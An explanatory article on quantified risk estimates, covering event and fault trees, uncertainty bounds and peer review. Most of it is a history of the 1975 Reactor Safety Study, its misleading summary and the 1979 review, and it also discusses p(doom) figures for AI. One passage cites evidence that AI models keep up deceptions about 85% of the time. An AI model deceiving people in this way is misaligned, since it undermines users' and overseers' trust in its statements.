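# Risk estimates for new technologies: peer review, uncertainty bounds and the public use of single figures

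## What a quantified risk estimate contains

A risk estimate gives the probability or frequency of a defined harm over a defined period. Engineers and regulators produce risk estimates for nuclear reactors, spacecraft, particle accelerators and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and researchers now offer them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some estimates come from calculations with thousands of components, while others are one specialist's considered guess. Governments use risk estimates to license a plant or choose between designs. Campaigners and journalists cite them in arguments about whole technologies, often quoting a number whose definitions few readers have seen.

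Much of the technical literature starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defined risk as the full list of answers, a set of triplets (s, p, x) that each give a scenario, its likelihood and its damage. Engineers usually fill in this list using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they break an accident into chains of events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) dates the first full-scope PRA to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and much of the vocabulary still comes from nuclear power.

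### The parts of an estimate

Nobody could check the statement "the risk of a nuclear accident is one in ten thousand", because it leaves out almost everything that would make it true or false.

A single risk figure does not specify the harm it measures. The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, separates three levels of assessment. Level 1 covers damage to the reactor core, Level 2 adds the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds deaths and sometimes economic losses outside the plant. The same accident therefore has several frequencies, which fall from one level to the next because some damaged cores release no radioactive material and some releases kill no one. Even the NRC still had no approved definition of a "large release" in 2013.

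The period and the system matter just as much. Nuclear analysts count in reactor-years, so five reactors running for one year make five reactor-years. Suppose the one in ten thousand is the frequency of core damage per reactor-year. A country with 100 such reactors accumulates 3,000 reactor-years in three decades, so it should expect 0.3 core-damage accidents and has about a 26% chance of at least one. An opponent of nuclear power can quote the 26% and a supporter the one in ten thousand from the same estimate.

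A risk estimate also includes the population at risk. Under one of the NRC's safety goals, the average person living within a mile of the plant boundary should face a yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from everything else. A plant could meet that goal and still, very rarely, have an accident that kills a great many people at once.

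The conditions under which an estimate holds are the part most easily left out. Some nuclear analysts have counted fires and floods inside the plant as "internal events" and others have not, and the NRC warns that documents sometimes use the phrase without defining it. An estimate may cover a reactor at power but omit the weeks when it is shut down for maintenance. By convention, analysts doing a Level 1 analysis usually require the safety equipment to work for 24 hours after the triggering event and treat the risk beyond that as negligible.

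The final parts are the number and its bounds, usually given as an uncertainty interval, a range said to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. A complete estimate, with invented figures, might read: "For this plant as built and operated, at full power, counting equipment failures and human errors but not fires, floods or earthquakes, the mean frequency of core damage is 2.7 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% interval from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000."

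### Event trees and fault trees

The NRC explains the basic calculation with a parachute jump. An event tree starts from an initiating event (the jump) and branches at each barrier between that event and disaster (the main parachute and the reserve). Suppose a club makes 1,000 jumps a year, the main parachute fails once in 500 jumps, and the reserve fails once in 1,000 times it is needed (all three figures are made up).

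| Path through the tree | Calculation | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main parachute opens | 1,000 × 0.998 | 998 safe landings |
| Main fails, reserve opens | 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.999 | 1.998 safe landings |
| Both fail | 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.001 | 0.002 deaths |

The club should expect one death in 500 years. A reactor's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has far more branches, but analysts calculate it the same way. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each barrier in turn, then add up the results for all the paths that end in the harm.

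The result depends on the 0.001, which must be the probability that the reserve fails *given that the main parachute has already failed*. An analyst who measures reserves on their own will get that probability wrong whenever the two failures share a cause. If one careless packer folded both parachutes, the reserve might fail one time in ten when the main has failed. The estimate would then be 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years, which is a hundred times the first result. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause disables several components that the analyst had assumed would fail independently.

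To estimate the failure probability of a barrier in an event tree, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure ("reserve parachute does not work") and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" and "or". The canopy may tangle, with probability 0.0009, or it may never leave the pack, which requires the rip cord to break (0.01) *and* the automatic opening device to fail (0.01). The probabilities of causes joined by "and" multiply if the causes are independent, and those of rare causes joined by "or" very nearly add, so the total is about 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001. *Fault tree*, a page in the NRC's public glossary, defines the analysis as continuing downwards until there are failure data for the part in question. The tree also shows where systems share a part, such as several pumps that depend on a single electricity supply.

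### Frequencies, probabilities and averages

In NRC usage, a frequency is an expected number of events per unit of time, and a probability has no units. People often use the two words interchangeably. In the parachute club, the main canopy fails twice a year on average. This is a frequency and cannot be a probability, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The probability of at least one failure in the year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. For rare events the two numbers are almost equal (a frequency of 0.002 a year gives a yearly probability of 0.001998), so confusing them often does no harm in nuclear work. It causes trouble when someone considers a longer period or counts many plants.

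Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They define the probability scale with a lottery in which you draw one coupon blindfolded from a mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you have that the number will be 632 or lower. Once two people share that scale, they can apply it to a horse race or to an event that can happen only once.

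An analyst who does not know how often a reactor core will be damaged can spread probability over the possible frequencies, for example with most of the weight near 1 in 100,000 per year and a little as high as 1 in 10,000. This spread is the output of a modern probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and anyone who wants a single number has to choose a point on it.

The single figure is usually either the median, which has half the probability on either side, or the mean, which is the probability-weighted average. For risks, the two can differ widely because a frequency cannot fall below zero but can be much higher than expected. Analysts often describe the spread by its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The invented reactor estimate above has a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10. If the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which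 is a common choice), the mean is 2.7 times the median. With the same median and an error factor of 30, the mean would be about 8.5 times the median.

The NRC generally works with means, which are useful for planning because the mean frequency, unlike the median, gives the expected number of accidents when multiplied by the number of reactor-years. Surveys of experts about AI often report a different kind of median, taken across people. If five specialists answer 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 11.4%. Both are pooled estimates, which are single numbers computed from several people's probabilities by a stated rule. In this example, using the mean instead of the median raises the estimate about elevenfold.

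### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation and remains even when someone understands the system fully, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Looking at the other three would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but which face lands upwards would still be a matter of chance.

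Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the unseen faces. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief (what the evidence supports) and the upper figure Plausibility (what the evidence does not exclude), and argues that a single probability is a poor tool where ignorance dominates, as it does for AI catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick took nearly the opposite view, writing that statistics is for handling data and probability is for handling the lack of it.

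The two positions are fairly close, since both methods show how much is unknown. Kaplan and Garrick would assign a probability to each possible die. If each hidden face has a one in three chance of a star, the long-run frequency of stars is 1/6 with probability 30%, 2/6 with probability 44%, 3/6 with probability 22% and 4/6 with probability 4%. The average is again 1/3, and the ends of the range are Lohn's 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn doubts that anyone has grounds for the probabilities assigned within that range, which seems fair for a die that nobody has turned over. Someone who has to bet on the next roll still needs a single number.

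The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. Analysts may not know the value of a failure rate (parameter uncertainty) or which description of a physical process is right (model uncertainty), and they may have left out scenarios (completeness uncertainty). The NRC treats completeness uncertainty as impossible to quantify, but Kaplan and Garrick proposed quantifying it by adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimating that category's frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet.

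### Why an estimate without a record is a judgement

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much can be learned from the absence of a disaster. Suppose a new technology has run for ten years without one, and one analyst puts the risk of disaster at 1 in 1,000 per year while another puts it at 1 in a million. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99.0% under the first estimate and 99.999% under the second. The record is only 1.01 times as likely under the lower estimate, so neither analyst has much reason to change their estimate. A technology that has never been used has no such record, so the initial estimate stays unchanged.

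Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can partly make up for a lack of accident data. A reactor design with no accidents behind it still contains pumps, valves and diesel generators, and other plants have records of how often those fail. Analysts must still use their judgement to list the scenarios, and to decide whether to treat two failures as independent and whether a pump in one plant resembles a pump in another. Where even component data are missing, they rely on expert judgement or on expert elicitation, a structured and documented procedure for collecting and combining specialists' probabilities. The final estimate can have the same number of decimal places whether its inputs were measured or guessed.

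AI is the harder case because few branches of its event tree can be estimated from records. Lohn cites evidence that models keep up a deception about 85% of the time, which could supply the probability for one branch. Nobody has comparable data on when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond, so an analyst who drew the whole tree would be filling in most of it by opinion.

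### Peer review, headline figures and p(doom)

Risk estimates depend so much on judgement that they are worth having peer reviewed. In a peer review, qualified people who did not produce the assessment examine it, and its authors reply on the record. The reviewers check whether the scope is adequate for the decision. In an example from the NRC, part of a PRA may be enough to support a plant's request to leave a diesel generator out of service for longer, but sorting all the plant's equipment by its importance for safety may take the complete model. The reviewers also check the data, including whose failures were counted, how many there were and on what equipment, and they check the model for missing branches and for parts that could fail from a shared cause.

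The arithmetic also needs checking, because it can go wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside. Suppose two identical valves must both fail, and the analyst thinks the failure probability is either 0.001 or 0.019, with even odds. The average is 0.01, and squaring it gives 1 in 10,000. But because the valves are identical, the same probability applies to both, so the correct answer is the average of the two squares, 1.81 in 10,000. Simple slips happen too. The NRC's glossary illustrates the mean with a team of players 4, 4, 7, 7 and 7 feet tall and gives their average height as 5 feet 8 inches, when it is actually 5.8 feet, or nearly 5 feet 10.

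Journal referees usually work from the manuscript, without running the model behind it, and advise an editor on whether the finding is sound and new enough to publish. Reviewers of a risk assessment need access to the model and the data. They judge whether the result can support a particular decision, and novelty does not count in its favor.

They should also read the summary against the analysis, because the summary is where most readers will find the headline figure, the single number that people quote without its bounds, conditions or definitions. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an online engineering textbook, also reduces risk to a single number, using the common formula of probability times consequences, in euros per year for instance. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading. One death every year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths have the same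 product, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk.

The best-known headline figure in the AI debate is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time spans vary from speaker to speaker, and often there is no written assessment behind the number for a reviewer to examine. Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, to show how much a single figure can leave out. A p(doom) of 25% could come from an expert who assigns 25% to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and 0% to ignorance, or from one who assigns 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to no catastrophe and 99.6% to ignorance.

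## The Reactor Safety Study: published in 1975, partly disowned in 1979

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 is the standard example of a risk estimate whose reliability was later challenged. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to reassure the public about nuclear power and hired a professor to calculate how often a reactor core would melt. His team's estimate was about fifty times higher than the figure the AEC was used to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC, published the study with a summary that made the result sound very reassuring. Within three years, an independent group concluded that it could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

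### Why the AEC wanted a probability

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it already had an embarrassing study of what a bad accident could do. Congress had asked for the study in 1957 while considering the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. WASH-740, the resulting report by Brookhaven National Laboratory, assumed a sudden loss of cooling water in which the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The AEC replied that such an accident had a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year, a figure it had obtained by polling experts.

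An update in 1965 made matters worse. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, describes two very different estimates of the probability of a major accident. One contractor, with very little operating data, could say only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second method gave between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Reactors had also grown since 1957, so the worst case was now perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update, but opponents of nuclear power knew it existed and kept asking for it.

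In March 1972 the AEC interviewed Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about leading a new study that would include probabilities. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met him, wondered whether the agency should dare to start before it knew how to do the work. Rasmussen warned him that the result would be imprecise. That August the AEC's chairman told Congress that the study would give the agency a basis for recommending whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act.

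The people who commissioned and ran the study wanted different things from it. Wellock reports that the AEC's general manager hoped it would supersede WASH-740. James Ramey, the most powerful commissioner, did not want Rasmussen to estimate consequences until he had convincing probabilities. Ramey also added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks, which later became the Executive Summary. Saul Levine, who ran the project from day to day, wanted a tool that regulators could use.

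In May 1973, Rasmussen persuaded the commissioners with a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. He had done little of the fault-tree work by then, and Wellock calls the estimate more judgment than method. In September he told a congressional committee that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC had thus told Congress what to expect before there was a calculation to review. This doesn't show that anyone rigged the answer, and the number Rasmussen eventually published was much less convenient than his early estimate.

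### From 130,000 accident sequences to 78

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, involved about 60 people and cost $4 million. It modelled two plants in detail, a pressurized-water reactor (Surry 1) and a boiling-water reactor (Peach Bottom 2), and used them to represent the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running in the United States by about 1980.

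The event trees for the pressurized-water reactor alone contained about 130,000 possible accident sequences. The team first removed those that made no physical sense, such as sequences in which electric pumps start after the plant has lost all electric power. That left about 650, which the team grouped by the amount of radioactivity they would release. It cut these to 78 by dropping the sequences in each group that were roughly a hundred times less likely than the leading ones, since they could hardly affect the total.

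This pruning was also the team's main answer to the problem of common-cause failure. In 51 of the 78 sequences, the failure of a single system or component was enough to turn the initial fault into a melted core, so there was no second system that could fail from the same cause. The other 27 involved only six pairs of systems, few enough to examine one by one. The argument is clever, but it works only for causes that are on the trees. A tree that begins with a broken pipe would omit a fire that burns through the cables of several systems at once.

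The failure rates used in the fault trees were much rougher than the trees' logic. Nuclear plants had not operated long enough to supply all the data, so the team also used failure rates from other industries. It estimated that the existing data were uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, and conceded that data on human error were sparse.

### The draft of 1974 and the regulators' comments

The draft, released in August 1974, estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. Wellock writes that regulators had repeated a figure of one in a million for so long that they had come to believe it, and that the draft ended that belief. Unexpectedly, most of the risk in the draft came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Regulators and their critics had argued for years about the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe or of the reactor vessel.

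In comments finished that November, the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) called the study a breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low. They thought its estimate of the core-melt frequency was substantially too high, partly because the study team had treated partial failures as total ones. A pump running badly, for example, counted as one that had stopped.

The staff were much less satisfied with the study's treatment of uncertainty. The team had calculated uncertainties for individual accident sequences, but it had asserted a range for the final risk to the public without calculating it. The staff also objected that the team had used medians where it should have used means, which in their view made the results too optimistic by a factor of about two. They questioned a "smoothing" step, in which the team gave each sequence a 10% chance of belonging to the neighboring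 release categories and a 1% chance of belonging to the ones beyond. As a result, some categories got most of their probability from their neighbors.

The harshest comment was about earthquakes. The team had estimated a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million of an earthquake stronger than the plant was designed to withstand. It estimated that the design earthquake would have a chance of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of melting the core. It concluded that earthquakes hardly mattered and left them out of the total. Multiplying the highest figures in the two ranges gives 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a fifth of the final core-melt estimate, and a stronger earthquake would presumably do more damage than the design one. The staff called the treatment too shallow to support the conclusion. In the final report, the team admitted that it had found the plants' earthquake design deficient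 in some respects, but it kept the conclusion.

### The final estimate and its bounds

The NRC published the final report in October 1975. It estimated the probability of a core melt at 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for the pressurized-water reactor and 3 in 100,000 for the boiling-water reactor. The team averaged the two and rounded the result to 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. The report gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, six times higher. It describes 1 in 20,000 as "somewhat higher" than the often-quoted one in a million, although it is fifty times higher.

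The team thought that the true value would almost certainly not exceed the upper bound. As support, it cited almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public. But even if cores melted at the upper-bound rate, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no melt in 2,000 reactor-years, so this record could do little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 20,000 from one of 3 in 10,000 or slightly higher.

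### The Executive Summary and "one in five billion"

Most readers saw only the twelve-page Executive Summary. It puts the chance of a core melt accident at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors, and gives no upper bound. The upper bound in the main report is equivalent to about 3 in 100 per year for 100 reactors. The summary's only uncertainty ranges are in the notes under the graphs, which give a factor of 5 either way for the nuclear probabilities and a factor of about 4 for the consequences.

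The graphs compare nuclear accidents with fires, dam failures, air crashes, hurricanes and meteorites. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear accidents to kill large numbers of people. The summary gives a probability of one in a million per year that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more, the same as for a meteorite.

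The NRC's press release repeated the factor of 10,000 and added that a person living in the general vicinity of a plant had a chance of "one in five billion per year" of dying in a reactor accident. That figure, too, comes from the summary, where it sits awkwardly with another table a few pages later:

| Cause of death | One person's chance per year | Expected deaths per year among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site |
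|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 | 8 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 | 2 |

Lightning is 2,500 times as dangerous as reactors by the first column and four times as dangerous by the second. At one in five billion, 15 million people would suffer 0.003 deaths a year rather than 2. The smaller number covers only people who die soon after the accident, and the larger one presumably includes later cancers. The press release used the smaller number, which is also an average over everyone within 25 miles, although the regulatory staff had pointed out in 1974 that the risk depends heavily on how close a person lives to the plant.

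The summary treats later cancers in a similar way. It says a one-in-a-million accident would cause 170 additional cancers a year in an exposed population of 10 million, which would normally have 17,000 a year, and that this increase should not be discernible. That is statistically correct, but the summary also says most of the cancers would appear over a few decades. At 170 a year for 30 years, the accident would cause about 5,000 cancers.

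When journalists repeated the meteorite comparison, they left out its conditions. In January 1979, Jim Lehrer told viewers of *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of public television's The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study had found a serious nuclear accident about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, once in a million years. In the study, that probability applied to an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths, and a core melt somewhere among the 100 reactors was 5,000 times more likely.

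### The critics

The fullest outside criticism was the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), which challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Henry Kendall, a physicist and one of the group's founders, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that 13 people had worked on the 200-page review. He called the study's main numerical findings technically bankrupt and doubted that engineers could yet make such a calculation, because reactors had not been running long enough. He said nobody could rule out that reactors were unsafe, though he did not claim that they were, and he denied that Rasmussen had been dishonest. He thought the AEC had badly needed a report that called reactors safe, and that such things sometimes come out the way people want, "consciously or unconsciously".

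Other critics brought up the space program. Bartel notes that NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s, got estimates with huge uncertainties, and begun to move away from the method just as the nuclear industry was adopting it. Rasmussen's team printed a letter in which NASA's administrator endorsed the technique, provided that the failure data were good enough.

The team received about 90 letters of comment on the draft and put its replies in a separate volume, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). The main report also contains some replies, and one of them suggests why critics felt ignored. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had reviewed reliability predictions for weapons and spacecraft and concluded that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of major new systems. The team wrote that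 it took this as confirmation of its methods, although the conclusion seems to cast doubt on them. It argued that the parts of a reactor were not new, and for two systems with enough operating history it had checked its predictions and found them right to within a factor of about 2.

Congressman Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. He later said that supporters of the industry had used the study to help pass Price-Anderson legislation, presenting it as a promise from scientists that people could relax. The NRC responded in July 1977 by setting up a Risk Assessment Review Group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara. Its seven members were chosen for their wide range of views and included Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power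 Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body.

### What the Lewis group found

After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* but criticized nearly everything the study team had built around it. They judged event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They also considered the study a conscientious and honest effort that gave the most complete picture of reactor accidents available.

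The reviewers could not say whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. The study team had underrated common-cause failures and had perhaps missed some accidents altogether, which would make the estimate too low. But it had also used cautious assumptions from the licensing process and given the operators no credit for improvising, which would make it too high. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed both problems. It disabled many of the backup systems together, and the operators then kept the core cool by means that no fault tree had included.

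The group was certain, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though it declined to say by how much. It blamed sparse data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and poor statistics, including incorrect methods that the team had invented. It was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team had claimed.

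Anyone who finds several large errors but can't measure them exactly, some raising an estimate and some lowering it, can be sure that its range is too narrow without knowing where the middle should be. Lewis had to explain this on television when Robert MacNeil asked whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought. Lewis said no, but "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were".

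Von Hippel went further than his colleagues in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was very loose, because it rested on a few hundred reactor-years without a melt. If he was right, the calculation could not provide the reassurance the AEC had commissioned it to provide.

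Lewis and colleagues considered peer review the best way to assure the credibility of such a complex study, and found the review of this one inadequate. One reason was that outsiders could not follow a calculation through the report, so they had little chance of checking it. The study team had also failed to acknowledge some cogent comments and evaded others.

The reviewers wrote that the Executive Summary described the report poorly and had lent itself to misuse. They said it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or put enough emphasis on the uncertainty of the probabilities. Lewis told the NRC that it was not really a summary. He thought someone had written it as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should never have been attached to the report.

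### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The NRC accepted the findings in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, which Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent to Udall and two other members of Congress. The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary, though people often remember the statement as a withdrawal of the whole study. It said it did not regard the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, and that nobody should use the absolute values uncritically in regulation or public policy. It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and promised to review its past letters and statements and correct them where necessary.

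The NRC did not withdraw the main report. It told its staff to keep using the parts that had enough data, and it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in its decisions. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would now also get the Lewis report and the policy statement.

The instructions to staff depended on the difference between absolute and relative uses of risk estimates. An absolute use relies on the number itself, as in "this system fails once in 10,000 demands". A relative use relies only on a comparison, as in "this design is safer than that one".

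| Material | What staff could do | What staff could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk results | Compare nuclear with other risks, if they indicated the wide uncertainty | Make the comparison without that warning |
| Risk assessment techniques | Rank accident sequences by importance, where the cases were similar enough | Estimate absolute failure probabilities for subsystems without adequate data and either quantified uncertainties or a conservative analysis |
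| The study's event probabilities | Compare alternative designs or requirements, taking the Lewis group's criticisms into account | Make them the principal basis for any regulatory decision |
| The study's model of accident consequences | Make relative comparisons, as a secondary consideration | License individual sites on it before refining and testing it |

Hendrie's enclosure also instructed staff who compared nuclear with other risks to mention how hard it is to have high confidence in estimates far below the values set by experience. Von Hippel was the only one of the seven members who had recorded nearly the same doubt, in a footnote.

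Relative use is safer than absolute use because an error common to two estimates cancels when one is divided by the other. Suppose an analyst calculates failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for one design and 1 in 50,000 for another, and both are ten times too low because the pump data came from a cleaner environment. The first design is still five times as likely to fail. But if the second design looks better only because it has three identical pumps instead of two, and the analyst has ignored common-cause failure, the comparison is also wrong. That error doesn't cancel because it affects the two estimates unequally, and the Lewis group had identified common-cause failure as one of the study's weak points.

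The study had done little damage to past decisions, at least by the NRC's own account. In late 1978 Harold Denton, the head of its reactor regulation office, asked his staff where they had relied on the study. His memorandum reached the public file with a letter from Stephen Lewis, an NRC lawyer, not the physicist (Lewis, 1979). Denton's staff found many mentions of the study but only three uses that needed another look. They had used it to review the planned Clinch River reactor and to judge whether backup power supplies were adequate. They had also used its overall core-melt figure as a benchmark for a safety goal on the failure of emergency shutdown systems, which was an absolute use.

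The same memorandum concedes that most of the NRC's correspondence about the study had not properly qualified the uncertainties, and that the results might have helped to allay concerns that deserved an answer. It also cites a memorandum by D. L. Basdekas as an example of the argument that reliance on the study had led to faulty decisions and misleading statements to Congress. A survey in which an office reports on its own reliance on the study is not strong evidence against that argument.

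Both sides read the policy statement as supporting their position. Kendall said that the nuclear industry's claim to have proven reactors safe had been "essentially demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the study's techniques more effectively. Taylor was right about the techniques, but the NRC no longer endorsed the summary or the overall number. Kendall was right that the industry could no longer claim proof of safety, although the Lewis group had given no reason to think that reactors were more dangerous than the study had estimated. Udall gave the best description of the situation when he said that nuclear power might be safer or less safe than the study had found.

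### EPRI's defense

EPRI agreed with the Lewis group on nearly everything except its refusal to say whether the study's estimates were too high or too low. In a report comparing the group's review with its own earlier ones, EPRI argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and, at the very worst, too low by a factor of less than 4. Applying those factors to the study's 1 in 20,000, for illustration, gives a most likely value of about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year and a worst case of about 1 in 5,000.

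The defense has some support from the AEC's regulatory staff, who had also thought the core-melt figure too high. But EPRI conceded more about the bounds than the Lewis group had asked for, concluding that the study's 5% and 95% error bars were too small by a factor of 13. EPRI then used much the same kind of analysis as the study to limit the possible optimism to a factor of 4, which takes a good deal of confidence after finding that an expert team misjudged its own uncertainty so badly.

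EPRI was also an interested party, because electricity companies needed favorable numbers. Its report came from Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had helped quantify the fault trees and event trees in the original study. A regulator could hardly have relied on the factor of 12 as an independent check, though neither fact makes it wrong.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve then stuck open and leaked cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

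The accident at Three Mile Island combined three things the study team had drawn attention to. It began as a *transient*, an event that requires the reactor to shut down and get rid of its remaining heat. It turned into a small loss of coolant, and human error made it much worse. In the main report, the team had named small losses of coolant as important contributors to core melt in pressurized-water reactors, the type involved, and had listed transients as another contributor. It had put the probability of a melt caused by a large pipe break at about 5 in a million per reactor-year, a tenth of the figure for the dominant accidents.

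The NRC had been slow to act on this. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the agency was giving too little attention to transients, small losses of coolant and human error in its research and regulation, although the study had shown their importance. In the January broadcast, Lewis had also called for an outside body to investigate minor reactor incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air accidents.

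Wellock credits the accident at Three Mile Island with restoring the study's credibility, and reports that the NRC afterwards used its insights in regulation. He works for the NRC, which has an interest in its pioneering study looking good, but anyone can check the ranking of accidents that the study published in 1975. The accident vindicated that ranking, but it was much weaker evidence for the study's estimate of the overall frequency of core melts, because a single partial melt is compatible with a wide range of frequencies and the team had modelled two other plants. Later core melts have provided a better test of the overall frequency, and in 1990 the NRC published a successor study, NUREG-1150, with new estimates for five plants.

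## Calculating uncertainty bounds and finding what they leave out

The Lewis group found that the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds were too narrow. If an analyst widens the bounds and keeps the median the same, the mean rises, so the correction also changes the estimate for anyone who uses the mean.

### How the error factor changes the mean

Two numbers determine a lognormal distribution: the median, m, and the error factor, EF. On any bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is

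σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

and the mean of the frequency itself is

mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

If the study's core-melt figure of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year is the median and its upper bound, six times higher, is the 95th percentile, then σ is 1.09 and the mean is about 9 in 100,000. If the team had the right median but should have used an error factor of 30, then σ is 2.07 and the mean is about 42 in 100,000.

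| | Error factor 6 | Error factor 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, per 100,000 reactor-years | 5 | 5 |
| 90% interval, per 100,000 reactor-years | 0.8 to 30 | 0.2 to 150 |
| Mean, per 100,000 reactor-years | 9 | 42 |
| Expected core melts among 100 reactors in 30 years | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of the distribution | 29% | 66% |

The jump occurs because, with an error factor of 30, two-thirds of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the possible frequencies (last row), the part of the distribution analysts usually know least about. A team that sets its bounds too narrowly will therefore understate the mean, even if its best guess is accurate.

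### Monte Carlo propagation

The bounds on a final estimate depend on the bounds on its inputs. A probabilistic risk assessment may have thousands of uncertain inputs, and usually no simple formula combines them, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. Some models of AI risk use it too. In an invented example, an accident requires a power cut, a backup generator that fails to start, and an operator who doesn't restore power in time. The median is 0.1 a year for the power cut, 0.01 for the generator failure and 0.05 for the operator's failure, and each has an error factor of 3.

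1. The analyst gives each input a distribution, based on plant records where they exist. Atwood, LaChance and colleagues wrote a guide to this step for the NRC, the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003).
2. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, say 0.14, 0.006 and 0.09.
3. It runs those values through the event tree. Here it only has to multiply them, which gives 7.6 in 100,000 per year.
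4. It repeats the draw and the calculation, perhaps 10,000 times.
5. The analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 500th is the 5th percentile, the 9,500th is the 95th, and the average of all 10,000 is the mean.

In this example, the median is about 5 in 100,000, the error factor is 6.7 and the mean is about 10 in 100,000. Multiplying the three error factors would have given 27, which is too large because the three inputs are unlikely to all be near the top of their ranges at once.

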